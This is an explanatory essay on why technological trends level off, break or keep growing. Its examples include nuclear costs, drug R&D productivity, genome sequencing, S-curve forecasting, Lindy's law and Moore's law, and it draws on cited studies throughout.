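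The cost of building nuclear reactors rose less in France. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that costs rose only modestly within France's series of 900-megawatt reactors, and that the larger increases came with moves to more complex designs. Escobar Rangel and Leveque also found that larger reactors cost more, but that builders learned from repeating the same type. They used figures from the French Court of Auditors, and found a smaller overall increase than earlier researchers had. Koomey and colleagues object that the Court left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs.

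Researchers disagree mainly about whether rising costs are inherent in nuclear power. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Their summary, Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, treats the United States as an outlier. It reports much milder increases in many other countries and a continuous decline in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs every plant. Koomey and colleagues reply that South Korea is the only one of the seven where costs fell in the modern era, and that the Korean figures come from the utility without an independent audit. They also object to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest, because a plant that takes longer to build accumulates more of it.

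China has since provided a second example. Using public sources, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that Chinese construction costs per watt had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed largely stable. They also found that American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, while French costs at least doubled. They credit China's stable regulation, cheap state finance and above all its domestic suppliers, since some Chinese components cost half as much as imported ones. A country can make that saving only once, which may be why costs stopped falling. But two decades of flat costs during a large building programme are hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear power must always become more expensive.

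The Chinese and Korean records suggest that the American cost increase was avoidable, but they are weak evidence that nuclear costs can fall steadily for decades, as solar costs have. Koomey and colleagues' explanation is that factories make solar panels in huge numbers, while builders assemble each reactor on its own site and have far fewer chances to repeat and improve the work. A forecaster could have used that distinction in the 1960s. Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* reports that, of the two largest programmes, the United States had 94 reactors and none under construction in early 2026, while China had 112 operating, under construction or approved.

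### New drugs per research dollar

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years, a fall of roughly a hundredfold. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the FDA approved 20 to 30 drugs a year for much of this period while research spending kept growing.

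The 2012 paper gave four main causes, and Scannell says in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still considers them broadly right. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good older drugs, most of them now cheap, which the paper called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators became more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and rarely relaxed a requirement once it was in place. Companies tended to respond to difficulties by spending more. They also overestimated how much mass-screening chemicals against single molecules would improve the odds of finding a drug that works in people.

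Scannell's later research concerns the predictive validity of the animal and laboratory tests that companies use to choose which drugs to try in patients. Predictive validity is how closely a test's ranking of candidate drugs matches the ranking that trials in patients would produce. According to Lubroth, the research shows that raising the correlation between test results and patient results by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates. A small decline in the quality of the tests could therefore cancel out large gains in screening speed.

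Scannell argues that success caused such a decline. Good tests led to good drugs for bacterial infections and high blood pressure. When the patents expired, those drugs became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for new ones. Generic drugs rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90%. Research moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the available tests are poor at predicting which drugs will work. On this account, chemists still have molecules and biological mechanisms to try, but they have run out of diseases with both a reliable test and a profitable market.

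The decline stopped around 2010. Had Eroom's law continued, the metric would have fallen below a third of its 2010 level by 2026. Instead, Scannell told Lubroth, it has "bumped around flat", although the earlier essay described a modest rise. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, partly because genetic methods help companies match drugs to rare diseases with simple genetic causes. The FDA counted 46 novel drugs among its 2025 approvals, half of them for rare diseases. Drugs for rare diseases have fewer potential patients, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery in medical benefit.

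The financial trends are less clear. In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the expected return on research at large drug companies falls from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovers to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose over the same 15 years from $1.19 billion to $2.67 billion. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, puts the cost above $3.5 billion and finds no lasting turnaround, mainly because so many drugs fail late in testing.

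Researchers noticed the decline early. Scannell cites a 1980 article in *Nature* about what was slowing drug innovation. Its end was harder to predict, and someone who extrapolated the 60-year trend in 2010 would have been too pessimistic.

### Trends that continued or sped up

The cost of reading DNA is the best-known case of a technology improving faster than its past trend predicted. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in October 2007, a halving about every 20 months. At that pace, it would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011. It actually cost about $7,700, a halving every five months since 2007.

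The cost of sequencing a human genome dropped between 2007 and 2011 because of a change of method. Older machines read DNA fragments in small batches, and from about 2008 the large sequencing centres adopted machines that read millions at once. Progress slowed once the centres had switched. After 2011 the cost halved only every two to three years, reaching about $500 in 2022. A forecast that extended the 2007–2011 trend would have been as wrong as one based on the years before it.

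Sequencing also shows that a metric can improve enormously without bringing the target much closer. The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2001 and 2011, but the number of drugs per research dollar did not rise, although many people had hoped that cheap genomes would lead quickly to new medicines.

Astral Codex Ten collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off and it didn't. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual additions of solar power would flatten almost immediately, but each time they kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling. Both sets of forecasters were right that the trend could not go on for ever, but they could not tell from this when it would end.

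Growth rates rose in several of the histories that AI Impacts collected. Book output in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers discovered a new family of materials in the 1980s, and then by 5.7 degrees a year. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, but began rising by 164 mph a year around the time jet engines arrived. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* explains that, in general, growth slows when it meets a constraint and picks up again when an innovation removes it. But growth may soon meet another constraint. The land speed record reached 763 mph in 1997 and had not been broken 25 years later.

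### A wider sample

AI Impacts surveyed 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs, looking for discontinuities, which are sudden jumps far above the previous trend. It measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it represented. If a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and then, after five years without a new record, jumps from 600 to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump of at least a century that was also a clear departure from an established trend.

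These proportions don't apply to technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a cash reward for examples. They also searched for images of abrupt graphs. They kept the cases for which they could find data, without a formal selection procedure, and expected the result to be heavily skewed towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies and estimates that about 4 of them, or 8%, would show a large and clear jump, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied. It cautions that even 8% may be too high.

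The survey also cannot be used to count plateaus. The calculation subtracts the years since the last record, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one step would not register. Most of the metrics are records, which cannot fall, so they would not show the loss of Concorde. No comparable survey of plateaus seems to exist.

The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size. It failed commercially as a passenger liner, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger ship. Telecommunications improved more steadily. From 1840 to 2015, as telegraph wires gave way to telephone cables and then optical fibre, the capacity of a link multiplied by its length never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend. New technologies arrived often enough, and were useful enough to pay for, that switching between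 them barely disturbed the trend.

### Sorting the causes

Six causes account for most of these breaks: a physical limit of the design, costs that rise faster than the value of further gains, loss of political or commercial will, regulation and safety, rising complexity, and progress that moves to another metric. Most cases involve more than one.

Propeller limits, airframe heating and transistor leakage each made further gains more expensive within a particular design, but physical limits did not stop any of the five metrics outright. What happened next depended on whether anyone would pay for the next gain or had an alternative. Air forces had missiles and satellites, and chip makers had extra cores, so progress moved to other metrics that served much the same purpose. Airlines had no substitute for Concorde, but too few passengers valued the saved hours enough to pay for a replacement.

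Apollo is the clearest case of lost political will, because the technology still worked when the money stopped. For nuclear plants and drugs, the effects of safety rules and complexity are hard to separate, because each new rule adds work and causes more disruption in a larger or more intricate project. Both also tend to accumulate. Regulators seldom withdraw a safety rule prompted by an accident, and once drug companies have treated the easier diseases well, the harder ones remain.

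These causes leave evidence in different places, and a forecaster who plots only the performance metric will miss most of it. Engineers can often calculate a design limit years before a technology reaches it, though they can't calculate whether someone will find a way around it. A loss of will may show up in budgets before it affects performance, as it did at NASA. Regulation and complexity tend to increase the inputs needed for the same output, such as engineering hours per reactor or research money per drug.

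| Metric | Before the break | Break | Main causes | What followed | Could people foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | +10% a year, 1955–65 | 1965–76 | Heat; cost above military value | Missiles and satellites took over the work | Largely |
| Fastest airliner in service | 585 to 1,320 mph in one jump | 1976; fell in 2003 | Too few paying passengers; sonic-boom rules | No successor in service | Yes, critics did by 1962 |
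| Processor clock speed | +30% a year, 1971–2004 | About 2005 | Leakage and heat | More cores per chip | Cause yes, date less so |
| Distance of crewed spaceflight | Doubled every 10–11 months, 1961–70 | 1970–72 | Lost political will | Robotic probes went farther | Yes, from budgets after 1966 |
| US nuclear construction cost | Falling in early reactors | About 1967, then +25% a year | Regulation, complexity, labour | Flat costs in China, reported falls in South Korea | Partly, from rising estimates |
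| Drugs per research dollar | −7% a year, 1950–2010 | About 2010, decline ended | Decline: old drugs, regulation, poor tests. End: partly rare-disease drugs | Roughly flat | Decline yes, its end no |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | −35% a year, 2001–07 | 2008, then −80% a year until 2011 | New method | Slower decline after 2011 | Direction yes, speed no |

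## Can a plateau be seen coming in the data?

Most of the causes of these plateaus left evidence outside the performance metric, in budgets, staffing or the physics of a design. A forecaster who has only the metric must look for signs of a plateau in the shape of the curve, which is difficult because the height of an S-curve's ceiling barely affects its early growth.

Suppose three metrics start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate. One is exponential and doubles every year. The other two are logistic, with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

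| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Gap between the logistic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 5% |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 | 18% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 | 46% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 | 72% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 | 85% |

In year 4, the two logistic metrics still grow at 99.8% and 98.4% of their initial rate, although one will end up ten times as high as the other.

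Measurement noise hides the difference for longer. If each yearly reading is typically off by 20%, even a forecaster who pooled all the readings and knew the exact starting value and growth rate could not tell the two ceilings apart with 95% confidence until year 9. By then the lower curve has reached a third of its ceiling and has fewer than two doublings left. Real forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from the same readings, so they would need even longer.

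### Fitting an S-curve to unfinished growth

Forecasters often fit a logistic curve anyway and read the ceiling off the fit. A common method uses the fact that a logistic metric obeys

ln(x / (K − x)) = g · (t − m)

where K is the ceiling, g the initial growth rate and m the date of the inflection point. If the forecaster knows K, the left-hand side plotted against time is a straight line, and fitting it is easy. Otherwise the forecaster tries many values of K and keeps the one that gives the straightest line. Early in the curve, a wide range of ceilings gives lines that are almost equally straight.

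To measure the errors in S-curves fitted to incomplete data, Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, generated 10,000 artificial logistic histories with known ceilings, added noise, cut them off at various stages and fitted curves to what remained. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only about 40% of the true value. For a product that would eventually reach 100 million users, a typical fit made at 5 million would put the ceiling at about 40 million. The fits also placed the inflection point about seven years ahead when it was ten years away. The ceiling was underestimated until the data covered 30–40% of the curve, but estimates of the initial growth rate were roughly right at every stage.

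That method suited the kind of noise in the simulation. Wagenvoort also fitted the curve directly to the raw values by non-linear least squares, a standard method. The median estimate rose to about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the ceiling to 20 times it. The downward bias also appeared with two other kinds of noise and with a different S-curve, so it probably doesn't depend on one set of assumptions.

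Wagenvoort's correction uses a bootstrap, a technique that estimates the error of a method by running it on simulated data. It has four steps:

1. Fit the real data, keeping the estimated growth rate and noise level, which are fairly reliable.
2. Simulate many histories with that growth rate and noise level and a known ceiling, and cut them off at different stages.
3. Fit the simulated histories and record how far too low the estimated ceilings are at each stage.
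4. Find the stage that best resembles the real data, and scale up the real estimate accordingly.

At 5% of the curve, this correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, with the middle half of the estimates between about 60% and 125% of it. But the correction works less well on noisy data, and it assumes that growth is logistic. Solar power's record is about five times as noisy as the main simulations. Wagenvoort's corrected curve for solar, offered as an illustration, reaches 9,035 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2030. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* puts the total at about 2,800 GW after 2025. To reach the projected capacity, the world would have to install solar at twice the 2025 rate for five years, so the correction may well have overshot in this case.

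A forecaster can also borrow information from technologies that have already levelled off. In a later chapter, Wagenvoort and colleagues collected 1,362 records of how technologies spread and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones. After they rescaled each history for its own ceiling, speed and date, a single curve accounted for 93% of the variation. It was slightly asymmetric, with a growth rate of

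g · (1 − (x/K)^(2/3)).

At a tenth of its ceiling, such a technology grows at 78% of its initial rate, compared with 90% for a logistic curve. It reaches its inflection point at 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%, and approaches the ceiling more slowly. Its growth therefore slows somewhat earlier than a logistic curve implies, which makes the slowdown a little easier to detect.

The researchers used this shape and growth rates typical of the collection to forecast 68 of the 120 technologies, starting from the point where each had reached 5% of its eventual level. The others lacked enough early data. The median error was less than a factor of two, even decades ahead. However, every technology in the collection had already come within about 20% of its estimated ceiling, technologies that failed early are missing, and the researchers chose the shape of the curve using the complete histories.

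The same method puts wind power at 12–63% of its eventual level, because wind's growth has visibly begun to slow. For solar the range is 0.3–14%, so the highest plausible ceiling is almost 50 times the lowest. Even with half a century of data, solar's growth is still hard to distinguish from a noisy exponential.

### S-curves against a simpler method

S-curves can also fail by predicting growth that doesn't happen. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. They used monthly counts of new papers in 148 research fields on the online archive arXiv. For each field they made two three-year forecasts, one from the first third of the record and one from the first two-thirds.

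The median errors were almost the same, at 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA. The mean error was 985% for S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because a minority of the S-curve forecasts had very large errors. Most of these errors came from young fields whose output was still flat. An S-curve must include a period of rapid growth, and the fitting procedure could match flat data well by starting that period just after the last observation.

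Glavackij and colleagues conclude that forecasters should prefer ARIMA, but their results support this more for young fields than for mature ones. In a smaller test set, S-curves fitted to two-thirds of the record had a mean error of 35%, against 50% for ARIMA. A neural network trained on many fields at once had the lowest mean error overall, mainly because it did better on the young fields. Like Wagenvoort's method, it could use data from elsewhere when a field's own record was short.

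### The spread of a technology and its performance

Neither study tested how well S-curves predict performance. Wagenvoort's histories mostly record how widely people used a technology, and Glavackij and colleagues counted papers, a measure of research activity.

*S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* explains that a technology's use and its performance grow for different reasons and have different limits. Use spreads as people hear about the technology from others, until everyone who wants it and can afford it has it. Performance improves as engineers gain experience, until the design reaches a limit. One can level off while the other keeps growing. Almost every American household had a television long before flat screens existed, and air travel kept spreading for decades after airliners stopped getting faster.

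The distinction matters for fitting because the spread of a technology often has an obvious ceiling. No more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator, so a forecaster can set K close to 100% and fit a straight line. Performance metrics such as cost per watt or operations per second rarely have a known limit. Wagenvoort's 120 histories are therefore encouraging for forecasts of adoption but weak evidence that a single curve describes progress in performance.

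### Plateaus announced too early

Many forecasters predict a plateau because they assume a trend has gone about as far as it can, not because they have fitted a curve. The International Energy Agency's solar projections are the best-known example. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted successive editions of these projections against actual installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the new data, then again projected nearly flat annual installations.

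The 2018 edition went further, with a main scenario in which annual installations decline to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world installed more than 600 GW. pv magazine also describes a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were far too low, so the agency's errors did not come from general pessimism about energy.

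These projections assume particular policies, so they are not pure forecasts. They also concern annual additions. If additions stayed constant, total capacity would still grow, but only linearly, which is a severe slowdown for a technology that has been growing exponentially.

The IEA's 2025 outlook again includes a scenario, based on existing policies, in which annual solar additions stay flat. They average 540 GW until 2035, about the 2024 level, according to pv magazine. The magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) describes a separate forecast in which installations dip slightly between 2026 and 2028, partly because of slowdowns in China and the United States. The agency's record is a good reason to doubt such projections, but it could be right this time, because it has named specific causes and annual additions grew by only about 12% in 2025.

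United Nations demographers went wrong on birth rates because their projections assumed that very low fertility would eventually drift back towards about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares the projections published between 2010 and 2019 with what happened:

| Country | Children per woman, 2010 | Children per woman, 2019 |
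|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.36 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| United States | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| India | 2.60 | 2.11 |

Successive UN projections showed fertility in South Korea and Finland turning upward, but it kept falling. The UN eventually changed its assumption. The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts* reports that demographers came to expect some countries to stay at very low fertility for years, and projected 30 million South Koreans in 2100. A more recent projection, reported by Inter Press Service, is only about 22 million. South Korean fertility was down to 0.75 births per woman in 2024.

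Do the Math chose several of its countries because their birth rates had fallen fastest, so its comparison exaggerates how often fertility fell more than the UN expected. A reader who had published a paper on the subject pointed out in a comment on the post that fertility fell less than the UN expected in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated.

In both cases the forecasters had built the levelling-off into their models rather than detecting it in the data. After each miss they updated the starting point but kept the assumption. Astral Codex Ten adds a 2026 example of an S-curve fitted to the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Results from the next model released soon contradicted it. These examples can't show that forecasts of plateaus are usually wrong, because they leave out the successful ones.

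### Forecasting from a trend's age

If forecasters can't tell from the curve where the ceiling is, and nobody understands the mechanism, they can still use how long the trend has lasted. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommends "Lindy's law" as the default, which means expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott gave a simple argument for this. Suppose a trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total. If the observer arrives at a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least Y times its present age from now if T is at least (1 + Y) · a, which is the same as saying that a/T is at most 1/(1 + Y). So

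chance of lasting at least another Y · a years = 1 / (1 + Y).

With Y = 1, the chance is one half. The rule also gives a 50% chance that the remaining life is between a third of the present age and three times it. Gott thought of the argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old, and predicted that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

Alexander applies the rule to progress in AI. Many people date the current era of scaling up models to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026. Two more years is 2/7 of its age, so the chance that it lasts at least that long is 1/(1 + 2/7) = 7/9, or 78%. The chance that it ends sooner is 22%, which matches Alexander's figure.

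Under Gott's rule, the trend's median remaining life is seven years, although Alexander's post says it should continue that long "on average". The mean is infinite, because the rule leaves a small chance of extremely long lives. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the median and mean remaining life cannot both equal the present age. If the mean equals the present age, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% (1 − 7/9) to 40% (1 − (7/9)²).

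Ord also describes a way to reach nearly the same answer without assuming a random observer. Suppose a trend has a fixed chance of ending each year, and the forecaster, not knowing that chance, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each year the trend survives makes the high values less credible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved this problem two centuries ago. After seven years without an end, the chance of surviving two more is 8/10, so the chance of ending is 20%. On this account, the trend's yearly chance of ending stays the same as it ages, but the forecaster gains evidence that this chance was low from the start.

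### What is wrong with the age rule

People rarely examine a trend at a random moment. The rule tends to underestimate how long a trend has left if they examine it when it first becomes impressive, because it is probably still young, and to overestimate the time left if they examine it when progress seems to be faltering.

The physicist Carlton Caves makes a deeper objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). Even if the moment is random, Gott's argument shows only that half of all things now in progress are in the first half of their lives. Once the forecaster knows the age of a particular thing, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last. The forecaster should take the distribution of their lifetimes, discard every lifetime shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. This reproduces Gott's rule for only one distribution, which has no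 characteristic timescale.

To make the point, Caves offered Gott a bet about dogs. People in Caves's department owned 24, six of which were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would not, and to give Gott odds of two to one. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

Supporters of the rule can point to Gott's own tests. Of the 44 plays running in New York on the day his paper appeared in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% ranges. But those ranges run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that means anything from about nine more weeks to 273 more years. Ord points out that even for human lives, if one guesses "as long again" once in every year of each life, half the guesses will be too high and half too low. Most of them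 will still be very poor. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* works through the example of the wheeled changing huts that swimmers used for about 185 years. The rule would have predicted their total lifespan to within 25% only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time they existed, and that fraction is the same for anything, however long it lasts.

The answer also depends on when the forecaster says the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI, which lowers the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 18%. The difference can be much larger, as with the cost of reading a genome. In October 2011, a forecaster could have dated the fall in cost from 2001, when the official record starts, or from late 2007, when the fall sped up. The chance of the trend ending within a year would have been 9% using 2001 and 20% using 2007. The fast decline had in fact already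 ended. Both dates are defensible, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

Caves's procedure suggests that a better approach is to collect many past growth trends and see how long they lasted. Without such a survey, the age rule is a reasonable check on anyone who is certain that a trend will end next year or last another century, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Forecasting from a known limit

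A forecaster who knows how the mechanism works should use that knowledge instead of the age rule. Alexander notes that in an epidemic, a forecaster can estimate the peak from how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible, without waiting for the case curve to bend. The speed limit of jet engines could also be calculated.

The reasoning behind Lindy's law also fails for a trend heading for a fixed ceiling, because an exponential metric below a physical limit has only a certain number of doublings left, and each one it completes leaves one fewer. Ord shows that the law can hold even if the risk of ending rises steadily with age, but not if the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in later life.

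Even a rough estimate of the limit is useful. The number of doublings left is at most log₂(K/x), where K is the limit and x is the current level, so a tenfold error in the limit changes this maximum by only 3.3 doublings. Wagenvoort's fitted range for solar spans about 5.5 doublings. The researchers' forecast for 2050 is similarly wide, from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). Its median, about 80, is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Someone who doubts that people will want six times that much by 2050 can use this judgment about demand, which is not in the growth curve, to reject the top of the range.

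In 2000, the trend in processor clock speed was 29 years old, so the age rule would have given only a 15% chance that it would end within five years. Engineers who understood transistor leakage had good reason to put the chance much higher, but Intel expected to find a way around the problem.

Some supposed limits are only assumptions. Energy modellers set minimum costs for solar that seemed to reflect knowledge of what limits costs, but actual costs fell below them. A forecaster who claims that a limit is near should be able to say what imposes it, how many doublings away it is, and what it would take to get around it.

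## What keeps exponential improvement going?

Transistor counts are the standard example of a long exponential, which lasted because engineers got around one apparent limit after another. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and one of its 2014 server processors had about 5.6 billion. The count doubled about every two years over those 43 years, the pace Moore had predicted in 1975. The 18-month doubling time often quoted as Moore's law comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was describing speed, not the number of components.

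Chip makers sustained exponential improvement by replacing technologies that had reached their limits, selling to larger markets, planning years ahead around the forecast, and spending more and more on research.

### One S-curve after another

Transistor density (the number of transistors per unit of area) has risen in steps, although it looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot covering half a century. In a 2021 article whose abstract appears in *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2022), David Burg and Jesse Ausubel fitted the density of Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 with a series of S-curves, each lasting about 9.5 years. In each curve, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for three or more.

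Growth over the whole period depends on how large the steps are and how often they come. If each new technology raises the ceiling by a factor R, and successors arrive every T years, then

long-run doubling time = T / log₂(R).

A tenfold increase in density every 9.5 years amounts to an average doubling time of 2.9 years, although density doubles every 1.8 years during the steep part of each wave. If the next successor took 19 years to arrive, the long-run doubling time would be 5.7 years, even if each wave were as steep as before. A forecast based only on the flat years would have predicted a plateau, while using only the steep years would have overestimated long-run growth.

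For chips, the successors included new transistor shapes and new ways of printing them. Around 2012 Intel replaced flat transistors with ones whose channel stands up like a fin, which let the gate control the current from three sides and reduced leakage. In the newest transistors the gate surrounds the channel. In 2019 manufacturers began printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is about a fourteenth that of the light they used before.

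Companies can prepare for such changes. According to Communications of the ACM, Andy Grove, who ran Intel, watched for any new technology that did a job ten times better than the existing one, and started research on it before there was a market for it. But a company can only switch to a successor that exists and that someone will pay for. Faster successors to the jet engine existed in the 1960s, for example, but air forces didn't buy them.

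### Chips, systems and users

In *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, Denning and Lewis (2017) argue that computing kept growing exponentially because chips, complete computer systems and the community of users all grew together. If any one had lagged, it would have held back the others.

Chips were unusually easy to improve because they consist of enormous numbers of identical parts. Engineers double the density by shrinking each component's length and width by about 30%, which halves its area (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). Most machines can't be improved this way. Denning and Lewis point out that a car that gets 1,600 miles per gallon would require about six doublings of today's best fuel economy, and no known technology could achieve that.

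A faster chip is of little use in a computer that spends its time waiting for data, so engineers also had to improve memory, cooling and communication. After clock speeds levelled off, manufacturers added cores, but 16 cores finish a fixed task only 6.4 times as fast as one if a tenth of the work must run in sequence. But people with more computing power often take on a larger task, such as searching more web pages. By Gustafson's law, if the sequential part stays the same size and the rest grows with the number of cores, 16 cores do 0.1 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.5 times as much work as one in the same time.

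These improvements began before the invention of the chip. Denning and Lewis cite data from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey in which computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009.

The number of users also grows exponentially at first, because each adopter shows the technology to others. Once the number levels off, companies need a new product to sell.

Denning and Lewis conclude that exponential growth in computing will probably last for many more decades. Their models explain well why each wave starts out exponential, but give no reason to expect that another technology will always follow. Denning and Lewis also cite a calculation that components could keep shrinking until about 2036, when they would approach the Compton wavelength of the electron, about 0.0024 nanometres. That is roughly a hundredth of the width of a silicon atom, so the size of atoms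 will stop ordinary transistors from shrinking long before then.

### Larger markets and shared plans

The cost of a chip factory also doubles about every four years, according to Rock's law, which Denning and Lewis describe as Moore's second law. Manufacturers paid for new factories and more research with the extra revenue from new uses for cheaper transistors, first in office computers and later in home computers and phones.

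This feedback works only if demand responds strongly to price. Suppose the price of a transistor halves every two years. If customers then buy twice as many, revenue stays the same, and so does a research budget set at a fixed share of revenue. For the budget to grow by 7% a year, customers must buy about 2.3 times as many transistors every two years.

Chip makers also turned the forecast into a plan. A manufacturer can't use a finer printing machine until other companies can supply suitable light-sensitive chemicals, masks and measuring instruments, and none of those suppliers wants to invest years before the others are ready. To coordinate them, the American Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps in the early 1990s. These set targets up to 15 years ahead and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. The roadmaps later became international, and the last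 edition in that series appeared in 2016. By then only a handful of companies made the most advanced chips, down from about twenty around 2000.

Such a plan makes progress look steadier than the technology alone would, because companies spend whatever it takes to stay on schedule. But scheduling a technology doesn't guarantee that it will arrive on time, or at all. The industry had expected to use extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, more than a decade before it did. Roadmaps also scheduled a move to larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, for about 2012, but manufacturers gave up on it. Denning and Lewis also consider self-fulfilment too weak an explanation on its own, because it doesn't explain why other industries can't double their performance just by agreeing to.

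### The rising cost of each doubling

If companies spend more whenever progress gets harder, a steady trend can hide falling research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested for this with a simple equation:

growth rate of the metric = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a highly paid scientist counts for more than a junior one. For Moore's law, it adds up the relevant research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms.

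Transistor counts doubled every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year compounded continuously. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. A doubling in 2014 therefore took 18 times as many researchers as one in 1971, and research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues found similar patterns elsewhere. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises their results for major American crops, whose yields grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research on them increased between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, they measured the years of life gained as fewer people died of particular diseases. The gain per researcher fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25 for heart disease and every type of cancer they studied. Across the American economy, research effort has risen about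 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. They calculated that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

### What counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They point out that the result depends on how much one idea is assumed to add to the transistor count. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large because the number of transistors added per year was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971.

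Corn is a less extreme example, from an essay published by the OECD. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. The annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% because the same gain was a smaller percentage of a higher yield.

In a reply printed with the criticism, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit and say that their subject is exponential growth. They had conceded in the original paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. A fixed percentage growth rate is the right benchmark for anyone extrapolating an exponential trend, because they are assuming that the rate will hold.

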